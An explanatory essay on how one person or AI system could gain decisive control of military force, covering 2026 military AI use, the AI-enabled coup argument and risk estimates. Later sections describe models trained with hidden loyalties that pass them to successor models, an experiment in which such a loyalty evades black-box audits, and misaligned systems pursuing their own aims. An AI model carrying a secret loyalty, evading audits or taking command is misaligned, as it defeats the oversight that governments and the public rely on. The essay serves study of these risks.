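# Control of military force by one person or one AI system: the arguments and the historical precedents

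## What it means for one agent to control military force

One agent controls military force when a single person or artificial intelligence (AI) system directs enough of it to defeat or deter everyone else who might resist. That amount is a decisive share, whether within one country or across the world, and it need not include most of the weapons. A few loyal brigades near a capital can be enough against a much larger army whose units are far away or unwilling to fight.

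For most of history, a ruler's control of military force was limited because other people had to carry the weapons, and they could refuse, desert or turn on the ruler. Writers on AI now ask whether machines could remove this limit. The argument is that once one agent controls a decisive share of force, nobody else can stop or reverse what it does, and its rule may become permanent. Some of those who accept the argument worry mainly about an ambitious leader with obedient machines, while others expect control to pass to a person or AI system that nobody chose. Other people think a single controller would be humanity's best protection, and sceptics doubt that anyone could achieve such control at all.

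### Ownership, authority and obedience

"Control" of a weapon can mean at least three things. Someone may own it, and so be entitled to keep, sell or scrap it. Someone may have the legal authority to order its use. And someone may be obeyed in practice when they give the order to fire or hold fire.

One government usually has legal authority over its weapons, the ability to launch them and physical custody of them, so the three are easy to confuse. They were divided in Ukraine after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 and left long-range nuclear missiles and bombers on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine claimed ownership of the warheads, and its parliament put the claim into a resolution in July 1993. But under an agreement that the successor states signed in Minsk on 30 December 1991, Russia's president had the legal authority to decide on any use of the weapons, with the consent of the leaders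 of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In practice Moscow had the launch codes, so Ukraine's president could not order a launch and had no sure way to block one. The crews at the bases had physical custody of the warheads, and Moscow and Kyiv competed for the crews' oaths of loyalty. Ukraine gave up the last of the warheads in 1996.

Whether one agent can rule alone depends most on whom the armed forces obey. A check is a person or institution that can stop or reverse a ruler's act, such as a court, a legislature or a soldier who refuses an order. But a court can only declare an order illegal, and its ruling has no effect if the troops carry out the order anyway. If the force is a machine, its obedience depends on who can give it instructions, rewrite its software or switch it off.

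A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state or its armed forces, as when Chile's military commanders overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973. In a self-coup, the person who seizes power is already head of government and removes the other branches' checks. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in April 1992 when he closed Congress and purged the courts with the army's support. Ordinary coup plotters must win over troops they have no right to command, or at least keep them in barracks, but a head of government already has the right to command and only needs the troops to keep obeying after the orders become illegal.

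### Dominance at home and dominance abroad

An agent that dominates one state may still be weaker than other states. A general who takes over a small country may have no armed rival inside its borders but still have to give way to any large neighbour. A state can also have a military advantage over all others without any one person having unchecked control of its forces. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but Congress, the courts and the voters could all restrain its president.

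Dominance at home could lead to dominance abroad. Suppose a ruler takes control of a decisive share of force in a state that is already among the leaders in weapons and AI. With no legislature to refuse the money and no court or opposition to object, the ruler can direct the country's factories, computing power and researchers towards arms. If that widens the country's lead far enough, the ruler gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or force large enough to allow complete domination of all rivals. The ruler might then disarm those rivals, or threaten to. Any of these steps can fail. Most countries are far behind the leaders, a ruler who has frightened off or imprisoned the best engineers may lose ground, and rivals who see the danger can arm, form alliances or strike first. The claim that control of one country could lead to control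 of the world therefore needs an argument for each step, and it seems much more plausible for a great power than for any other state.

A ruler who used a decisive strategic advantage to take control of the world would create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its supremacy. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI system. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage could also decline to use it.

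Lock-in, a separate idea, means that a ruler, an institution or a set of values cannot be displaced for a very long time. A dictator with complete control of a country has not achieved lock-in if the regime will probably collapse when the dictator dies. Lock-in also does not require a singleton, since several entrenched regimes could divide the world among themselves and each last for centuries.

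### Three meanings of "a single AI system"

When people warn that "a single AI system" might control an army, they can mean quite different things.

Control by one AI system may mean a shared command system, in which one program takes in sensor reports, picks out targets and assigns them to many weapons at once. People still set the program's aims, but far fewer people stand between the order and the weapon, and whoever has the highest level of access to the program commands everything it directs. Small versions of such systems are already flying. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown uncrewed combat jets in formation and through tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range.

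Control by one AI system can also mean that many military systems run copies of the same model. An AI company trains a model once, and customers then run many copies of it. A navy's planning tool and an army's drones could use copies of the same model with no link between them and no common commander. If the model has a serious flaw, so does every system built on it. The same is true if the model has a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve someone other than its apparent master. A model used throughout a force is therefore a single point of failure, meaning one person, system or flaw that can subvert or disable the whole force.

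The US Defense Department has come close to this arrangement. In September 2026 Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said it had been a mistake that the Pentagon "was solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The model came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Michael said he worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors, a much milder concern than sabotage or secret loyalty. But the episode also showed how much influence a supplier can have. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring certain uses of its models connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply chain risk, and by September had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other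 suppliers' models. The two sides were still in court. Anthropic's terms could be seen as a check on the government or as a private company's hold over an elected government's forces, and this disagreement recurs throughout debates about military AI.

The most extreme meaning is an AI commander, a system that decides what the force will do and whose orders the force carries out whether or not any human agrees. A government might appoint such a system, or a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might acquire the position against everyone's wishes. An AI system could also control the force in practice while a human officer keeps full legal authority and signs every order, if the officer has so little time or independent information that he or she always follows its advice.

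The three are worth keeping apart because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Several suppliers' models can all feed the same command system, and something like this has happened at the Pentagon with the Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for handling battlefield data, built by Palantir. By Michael's account, Maven's users had moved from Anthropic's model to versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, so the department depended less on one model. In the same month, Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, so more of the department's analysis ran on one platform.

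### How far automation had gone by late 2026

As of December 2026, no AI system ran any country's armed forces, but militaries used AI widely for particular tasks. How much of this use counts as "autonomous" depends on the definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, pointed out that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition.

The human role is often described by its distance from a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, distinguished three arrangements in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*. With a human in the loop, a person approves the decision before the machine acts. With a human on the loop, the machine takes the initiative while a person supervises and can step in. With a human near the loop, people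 influence the machine's thresholds, its intent and the way it frames choices. Annett argued that fighting now moves faster than unaided human thought, and that forces should shift between these arrangements as tempo and the risk of escalation change. If forces did this, a person would probably have the fewest chances to refuse a particular strike when the fighting was fastest.

Armed forces have used AI most for targeting and planning. Maven combines intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, a period that included the US war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war, or about 340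 a day. The figure doesn't show how many of those targets the software found or how closely anyone examined them. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

People remained responsible for these strikes, but that did not guarantee careful judgement. On the first day of the war, 28 February, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that a US inquiry traced the strike to old data that still marked the school as part of a military compound next door, and that officials blamed the data, not the technology. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Israel's forces had earlier used Lavender, an AI-assisted system that reportedly produced a database of about 37,000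 potential human targets in Gaza.

The tools elsewhere in the US military were much less impressive. One official told Vincent that work took four hours on government systems but 20 minutes at home with a commercial model, partly because staff could not build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) on the department's general-purpose platform. A shortage of secure computing power was one obstacle to further progress.

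The clearest American example of machines under a human's direction is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. In early October 2026, one F-22 pilot gave orders in flight to a single drone of this type, a YFQ-44A. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's description of the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued high-level directives, which the drone's own software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

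The same type of jet had already fired a missile at a simulated target in a test that the Air Force announced in July. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator alone decides on each release. In the same announcement, a general praised the aircraft's ability to "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the pilot authorises the shot and the machine carries out the steps. How much the pilot decides then depends on how wide the parameters are. A pilot who approves one missile against one aircraft has made the decision, but a pilot who approves fire on anything hostile in a large area for the next hour has left most of it to the software. The requirement for a human decision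 is also a policy that a later government could change.

Russian drones that struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 appear to have chosen their exact targets without a human operator. The attack killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, lists the reasons Ukrainian specialists believe no human guided the drones in their final approach. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. They could read the terrain images and code stored on the computer from the fatal drone, and said these revealed the kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. On this account, an operator chose the general target before launch, such as a petrol station, and the drone chose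 what to hit there, such as a propane tank.

The evidence is strong, though it comes almost entirely from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, but the published article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. In Moffett's account, the drones were looking for fuel canisters, and one miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, so the machine may not have selected the victims. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukraine has also been testing drones that choose their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, with no reported deaths as of August.

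The Zaporizhzhia attack was serious, but it differs from one AI system controlling an army. A drone without an antenna can't receive commands after launch, even from a central AI, so nobody can recall it or redirect it against a new enemy. It does remove the operator who might have looked at the screen and held back. A shared command system would need the opposite design, with every weapon in constant contact with the centre, and an enemy can jam that contact.

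Human institutions were meanwhile bringing drones under more central direction. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's 12th combatant command. It would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer and begin operating by 1 October 2027. The commander would be a human who answers to the defense secretary and the president, and Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. Vincent (2026) obtained the planners' memo of 30 November for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

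## The view that obedient machines remove the soldiers' power to refuse

Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd or close a parliament may refuse. Some writers on AI argue that if drones and robots replaced them and obeyed one person, that person could use force without persuading anybody, and nobody inside the force could stop an illegal order.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power over a state, and that this could happen in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI companies are the most likely to try.

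### The argument step by step

The argument has five steps:

1. Rulers need many other people to use force, run the government and keep the economy going.
2. Those people can refuse, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing.
3. Advanced AI will be able to do their work, including the physical work of soldiers.
4. Developers could make AI systems that obey one person even when that person breaks the law.
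5. A ruler with enough of these systems could therefore seize power, or hold on to it, without anyone else's agreement.

Davidson and colleagues cite examples of people refusing, including soldiers who would not help with coups, company whistleblowers and the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973. President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals didn't save the prosecutor's job, but they alerted the country, as an obedient machine would not have done, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor within weeks.

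A ruler who expects soldiers to refuse an order may also never give it. Much of the restraint on rulers would then be missing from the historical record, so its strength is hard to judge.

The claim that AI could do everyone's work depends on technology well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They do not expect a shortage of machine workers. By one estimate they cite, the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, that company could run the equivalent of one million to ten billion human workers.

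Software alone can't guard a roadblock, however, and Davidson and colleagues accept that robots need significant progress before they can match people at every physical task. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and could cost less than $1 an hour once manufacturers produce robots in large numbers. Even at that price, robots would still have to do a soldier's job well, so this part of the argument is more speculative than the part about office work.

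The step from capable machines to obedient ones is the heart of the report. A commander has to earn soldiers' allegiance and can lose it again, whereas a developer could train an AI system to obey a particular person or small group above the law and the institutions of the state. If the developer does this openly, Davidson and colleagues call it singular loyalty. (They also discuss secret loyalties.)

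None of this requires the AI to malfunction. Much AI safety research aims to make systems reliably do what the people in charge intend. If it succeeds, those people could use the systems to stage a coup. If it fails, a ruler might seize power with machines that later turn on the ruler. Davidson and colleagues think a coup is a danger in both cases, although nobody would be likely to attempt one with obviously unreliable machines.

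The new ruler would also be unusually secure afterwards. Rulers who take power with the help of generals or a party normally have to keep them content, but this ruler could replace even the closest allies with machines. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to society as a whole, arguing that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation.

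Davidson and colleagues think such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely, since AI systems could go on pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future. But they add that if the ruler controlled only one state, other states could still intervene and prevent this. In a shorter post about the report, with the same title, they suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup first in the United States, or in whichever country led in AI, and expand from there.

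### Why anyone would build machines with singular loyalty

Davidson and colleagues partly agree with the objection that no democracy would knowingly buy an army that obeys one person above the law. They expect strong pressure to make AI systems follow laws and ethical norms as well as leaders' instructions, and they expect scrutiny to be closest in government and the armed forces. But they give several reasons why this scrutiny might fail.

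A demand that military robots obey the US president would not sound like a plan for tyranny, because the president has legitimate authority as commander-in-chief and human soldiers already have a general duty to obey. A president might want obedient systems just to get things done faster, and Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible scenarios begin with someone who seeks a moderate amount of power. That person might never misuse the systems, but a successor might. Leaders who foresee this have a reason to hold back, and their report mentions George Washington and most of the presidents after him, who chose not to seek a third term. Relying on every leader in every country to show the same restraint would be risky.

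It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when its orders conflict with the law. Suppose a president declares an emergency, a court rules the declaration invalid, and the president's lawyers reply that the court has no jurisdiction. A machine instructed to obey both the law and the president must decide whose account of the law to accept, perhaps with little information. A soldier can check what is happening by phoning home or looking out of the window, but an AI system's operators can give it false reports about recent events or train it on false claims. A machine that required legal proof before every action would be safer in such a crisis but nearly useless in battle.

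The "all lawful purposes" standard that the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic has a related weakness, because it doesn't settle disagreements about what the law allows. But nobody in that dispute was proposing robots loyal to the president.

The last reason is that a war, or the threat of one, could lead a government to deploy military AI before anyone had settled these questions. A pandemic or natural disaster could have a similar effect in civilian government, because emergency powers let a leader act with little oversight.

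Davidson and colleagues combine all this in a scenario. Tension with a rival power is rising, and military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and everyone wants them in service quickly. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying clearly which comes first. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances carry out illegal orders that could enable a coup.

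In this scenario, the developers leave a gap in the rules and the head of state benefits from it. It is the most believable of the report's scenarios because nobody has to decide to build an army loyal to one person. In another, a popular president openly demands that AI systems throughout the executive branch put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. That could happen too, but only if several institutions saw the danger and still failed to stop it.

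### Command as a network

Davidson and colleagues mostly compare an army of people with an army of machines. But machines would probably replace soldiers in stages, and Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains why the danger could grow long before every soldier had been replaced.

Torges describes an army as a network. Orders start at the top, and officers at each level break them into smaller orders for the level below. "Take and hold this island" eventually becomes instructions to steer a ship to a set of coordinates and to prepare the landing craft. This works only if people lower down usually set aside their own wishes and obey, since otherwise the parts of the army would work against each other. But they keep some independence. An officer may question an order that doesn't fit what the unit can see, carry out a reckless order slowly, or refuse one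 that is clearly unlawful. Torges calls this a safety valve, because a corrupt order from someone high in the network doesn't automatically reach everyone below.

Automation removes the power to refuse one level of command at a time. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, a pilot directs a handful of drones that replace other human pilots, who could have hesitated or objected. An F-22 pilot tested a small version of this in October 2026 by directing a single drone. At the next stage, a lead drone receives a broad objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divides the work among a swarm, so the nearest human is one level higher. Other machines could coordinate the swarms, and still others could coordinate those, until a single person commanded a force that passed down every order without resistance.

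Torges argues that the risk is greater when fewer people or machines control a decisive share of the force. By default, their number falls each time a machine replaces a human, and a handful of commanders is much easier to corrupt than a thousand. His argument covers hackers and misaligned systems as well as ambitious leaders, but a leader already at the top has the least additional control to gain.

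He also thinks militaries could arrive at this position without anyone wanting to concentrate power. Machines don't tire or freeze under fire, and a force without friction acts quickly and coherently. Once one country gains these advantages, its rivals may feel they have to match it. A general could therefore support every step towards automation for sound military reasons and never consider their combined effect.

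The loyal wingman is better evidence of the direction of change than of a present danger to any constitution. Fighter pilots seldom decide whether a coup succeeds. That usually depends on who controls the capital's streets and government buildings, and people still do that work. Under current US policy, a human also approves each weapon release by the drones. Robots that replaced palace guards, riot police or infantry stationed near a capital would matter much more to Torges's argument, even if far less sophisticated than an uncrewed jet.

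### When many hands restrain a ruler

An example with invented numbers shows how the power to refuse could make an illegal order likely to fail. Suppose a president gives an illegal order that will succeed only if at least 15 of 20 commanders carry it out, and each commander independently has a 60 percent chance of complying. On average 12 will comply, and the chance that at least 15 will is about 13 percent.

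Now suppose that one AI model decides for all 20 units, and that it also complies with probability 0.6. The units all move or all stay put, so the order succeeds 60 percent of the time. The ruler's chances rise because one decision has replaced 20, even though the model is no more obedient than the average officer.

The result changes if compliance is more likely. When the probability of compliance is 0.8, the order has about an 80 percent chance of success with either 20 officers or one model. At 0.9, the officers are the worse safeguard, since the order succeeds about 99 percent of the time with them and 90 percent with the model. Needing many people's cooperation restrains a ruler only when refusal is common enough, so an army whose officers nearly always obey would lose little restraint if a model replaced them.

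How common refusal must be depends on how many commanders the ruler needs. If the order needs only 12 of the 20, and each complies with probability 0.6, it has about a 60 percent chance of being carried out, so the commanders are no better a safeguard than the single model. If it needs only ten, the chance is about 87 percent. This is a problem for the argument when a small force is enough, as Davidson and colleagues note a few battalions were for some past coups, provided that they could keep other forces from intervening. In such cases, refusal by everyone else does not stop the coup unless some of them also fight back.

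The example also assumes that officers decide independently. Real officers talk to and watch each other. If all 20 would follow whoever moved first, they would already behave much like a single model, and replacing them with one would change little.

A model with singular loyalty would comply every time, so a ruler might not need to automate the whole force. In the table, 15 of the 20 commanders must still comply, and each remaining human still does so with probability 0.6.

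| Commanders replaced by obedient machines | Human commanders who must still comply | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 20 | 13% |
| 5 | 10 of 15 | 40% |
| 10 | 5 of 10 | 83% |
| 15 | none of 5 | 100% |

Replacing half of the commanders removes most of the restraint, even though the remaining officers are no more obedient than before. The exact percentages apply only to this example, but the example supports Torges's claim that the risk rises well before full automation, and it suggests that the rise could be steep in the middle.

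A ruler with machines might also know in advance whether they would support a coup. Sounding out 20 officers is dangerous, since any of them may report it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a head of state could use AI advice to work out which AI systems would help. If the ruler could privately test a copy of the military's model, an estimated 60 percent chance of obedience would become a yes or a no before anyone took a risk.

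Machines can also be safer than soldiers by the same arithmetic. A single model that carried out only one illegal order in a hundred would be a much better barrier than the 20 officers in the example, who let through about one in eight. So whether machines are more dangerous than soldiers would depend a great deal on a few design decisions, and on who could make or change them.

### The presidency and its civil servants

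Besides soldiers, a ruler needs officials to draft decrees, pay the police and keep the ministries open. Rozenshtein (2025) applied a similar argument to the US presidency in an October lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. He is a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division.

American lawyers have long argued over the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein thinks practical obstacles have limited presidents' control more than constitutional ones. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies. Officials delay instructions, misread them or never learn what the president wants. After Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, won the presidency in 1952, his predecessor Harry Truman predicted that "nothing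 will happen" when Eisenhower gave orders from the Oval Office.

Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove this obstacle. The government could train a model on a president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, and use it to check every memo and recommendation against the president's likely wishes. He calls this imagined system "TrumpGPT". It could produce a presidential opinion on matters the president had never heard of, such as a wetlands permit or a rule about organic labels. Staff could periodically check a sample of its answers with the president.

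Rozenshtein points to an early step in this direction. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. The team later used AI to assess whether employees' work was critical to their agency's mission. Rozenshtein infers that similar software could search all of the government's messages for dissent or disloyalty, though he does not say that anyone had used it that way.

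His argument requires much less from technology than the coup report does. He says that tools available now or within a few years would be enough, and that the civil servants could all keep their jobs. But his argument also establishes less, because an official who knows exactly what the president wants, and knows that software is reading her email, can still refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Surveillance makes refusal riskier, whereas replacing the official removes the possibility. The lecture is mostly about civilian agencies, so applying it to the armed forces is an extrapolation, though a government could presumably monitor officers' messages with the same software. In a later article, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) predicted that AI would displace federal workers sooner or later, under this administration or another. That would bring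 the civil service closer to the situation Davidson and colleagues describe.

Control of the bureaucracy is one of five ways Rozenshtein thinks AI could strengthen the presidency. The others are permanent emergency powers, the automatic enforcement of every law, enough government messaging to drown out opponents, and secret operations too fast and obscure for Congress or the courts to review. He illustrates the last with an imaginary cyberattack. At 3:47 a.m. an American military AI detects a foreign probe of the electrical grid, and within three minutes it has disrupted the other country's military networks. Congressional leaders learn about it from the news later that day.

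The president in the story also had no part in the operation and hears about it at breakfast. Automation at this speed takes decisions away from the person at the top as well as from subordinates. A ruler who wanted personal control would have to slow the machines down, or foresee the situation and set their rules in advance. Obedient machines may therefore give a ruler less day-to-day control than the phrase suggests, though this matters little if the ruler's aim is simple, such as arresting the members of a legislature.

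Lawfare, a website on law and national security, ran both the lecture and a reply to it. The reply's author worried more about information flowing up to one "Presidential Model" that helps the president decide than about many copies of a model spreading the president's views downwards. Such a president would know far more about the government than any predecessor, but would depend heavily on one system for that knowledge.

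The strongest reply to Rozenshtein is that voters choose the president but not the officials who slow the president down. If a civil servant quietly blocks a lawful policy, the voters who supported it lose some of their say in government. Rozenshtein considers and rejects a version of this argument, which holds that a system that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would make government as accountable as possible. He thinks that friction and dissent inside a government may be what protects a country from tyranny.

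The same difficulty is sharper with soldiers. Troops who can refuse an illegal order can also refuse a legal one, and officers who stop obeying an elected government are often on their way to overthrowing it. A force of machines that reliably obeyed the lawful president would make that kind of coup much harder. Davidson and colleagues would presumably accept this, since they want military AI to follow the law rather than any one person. But the power to refuse therefore carries a risk, and a country with restless generals and a law-abiding president might gain from giving it up, at least while that president remained in office.

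### Estimates of the risk

Hardly anyone has put numbers on these fears. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The piece was published under a pseudonym on 26 November 2026 and also appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

The estimate depends on two large assumptions. The first is that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before the end of the century. The second is that they will solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. By the same reasoning, a reader who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both are true would put the risk at a little under 12 percent, plus whatever risk remains if either is false.

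More than half of the 23 percent comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government allies with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on a company's leader total only about 8 percent, mainly because the company would have to overcome its own government, which could see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

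This fits the claim by Davidson and colleagues that people with legitimate authority have an advantage, but the estimate doesn't measure how much soldiers' refusals matter. An autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies may already have an obedient army, in which case the strength of rival states is the check that fails. The threshold of 25 people also allows for a small ruling group whose members could restrain each other.

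The 23 percent figure is a considered opinion. According to nonplus, the ranges around it are wide, and it combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep a person's guesses consistent with one another, but it can't make them more accurate. The estimate is also not independent support for the reports by Davidson and colleagues and by Torges, because Forethought published all three. And because nonplus assumes that AI systems do what their controllers intend, the estimate excludes futures in which the systems don't do what anyone intends.

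## The view that control could pass to someone nobody chose

The machines might obey somebody other than the president, contrary to what people who fear an all-powerful president assume. The company that built the AI system could have given it a hidden loyalty, an intruder could have found a flaw in it, or the system could be pursuing its own aims. In each case the machines would keep following the official commander's orders until one conflicted with what the real controller wanted.

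### A developer with a hidden hold on its models

Davidson and colleagues compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy. It would do its job well, pass its security tests and wait. It would work out for itself what would help its hidden master, even in situations nobody had planned for, whereas a backdoor makes a model do some fixed thing when it meets a particular trigger.

They think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to build a secret loyalty into military AI, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also do it. The executive could do this without tampering with a military robot, because AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. The executive could start with a model that only the company's researchers use. That model would put the same loyalty into its successor, and so on, until its descendants were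 running weapons. The first insertion would be the hardest, because other models or the remaining human staff might notice and object. After that, the systems building each new model would already share the loyalty.

This would give the executive a decisive share of force only if several conditions were met. The company must have automated so much of its research that few people see how it trains a new model. The loyalty must survive every later round of training, including any that the military does itself, and auditors must fail to detect it. The military must then put the company's models in charge of enough weapons to outmatch the forces that still obey the government. Finally, the machines must act together at the right moment without a rehearsal.

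In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed. In *AI Integrity*, a 2026 policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf, but might soon acquire them.

### Experiments on finding hidden loyalties

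In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find such a loyalty in fairly small models. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to favour one politician. Each model was trained to encourage users to act on extreme views if doing so would benefit the politician, and to behave like an ordinary assistant with everyone else. In new conversations with users who held such views, the loyalty appeared about 70 percent of the time. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of cases when the user's views did not fit or the conversation concerned a different politician.

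Lamerton and Roger then took the role of auditor in five stages, knowing more at each one. They questioned the models directly, wrote the start of an answer for the models to continue, and had the models write both sides of a conversation. At the first three stages, none of roughly 1,350 replies revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. An automated auditing program did no better. Once the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the most successful technique worked 17 percent of the time.

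Inspecting the training data was more useful. A separate AI model read samples of 100 training conversations and rated how worrying each one looked. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it rated most worrying were poisoned. But a sample of 100 would contain about a dozen poisoned conversations, so it probably gave more than half of them a lower rating. Analyzing the model's internal activity may also help. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which some researchers gave models hidden objectives and others searched for them. Direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but analyzing the models' internal activity could recover the objectives.

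All this falls far short of showing that a company could capture an army. The models in the 2026 experiment only talked to users, and nobody tested whether they could pass the loyalty to a successor. The loyalty was also hard to instil. A simple backdoor took fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 and still failed to appear nearly a third of the time. But the results suggest that an army shouldn't rely on questioning a model about its loyalties, especially if the army doesn't know whom to suspect.

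### A state that depends on one company

A company might not need to hide anything if the state could not defend itself without the company's help. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, states will need AI to find holes in their software before an attacker's AI does, and perhaps to stop drones that can hunt down anyone anywhere. She argues that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries.

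That is not yet dependence on a single company. In June 2026 Cotra described the leading companies' models as fairly interchangeable and only a few months apart. But she thinks a lead of a few months could matter far more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the leader's model is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's model is eight times as capable.

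At some point, no other company's AI and no human institution might be able to protect a country from the leading company's AI. In Cotra's words, we would then have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The police and the armed forces would have only one possible supplier. If that supplier had trained its model to obey its chief executive, or to follow the company's own values, instead of obeying the chain of command, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

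This route to a decisive share of force requires a sharp acceleration in research, a lasting lead, and a government that does not step in while it still can. The last condition is the most doubtful, because a government has the means to stop a company and new weapons need factories as well as designs. One reader of Cotra's essay replied that partial or full nationalisation of the AI companies was much more likely, in which case the danger would again come from the head of government.

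When the Pentagon moved away from Anthropic in 2026, competitors' models were good enough to take over most of the work, which shows that this kind of dependence on one company was still far off. Cotra worries about a time when competitors' models would not be good enough, and the episode is little evidence of what would happen then.

### A flaw that every copy shares

An intruder who had no part in building an army's machines could still turn them against the army by exploiting a flaw in a model that many of them use.

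Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, so an input that makes one copy misbehave will usually make the others misbehave too. Suppose an army has 100 drones, each with a one in 100 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one drone fails each day and the army copes. If they all come from one shared flaw, no drones fail on most days, but about one day in 100 they all fail at once. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a commander who looked only at the average would miss the difference.

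In practice, copies of an AI system may have different sensors, instructions and additional training, and many of their ordinary mistakes won't coincide. But an intruder would look for an input that works despite those differences, and would need to find only one.

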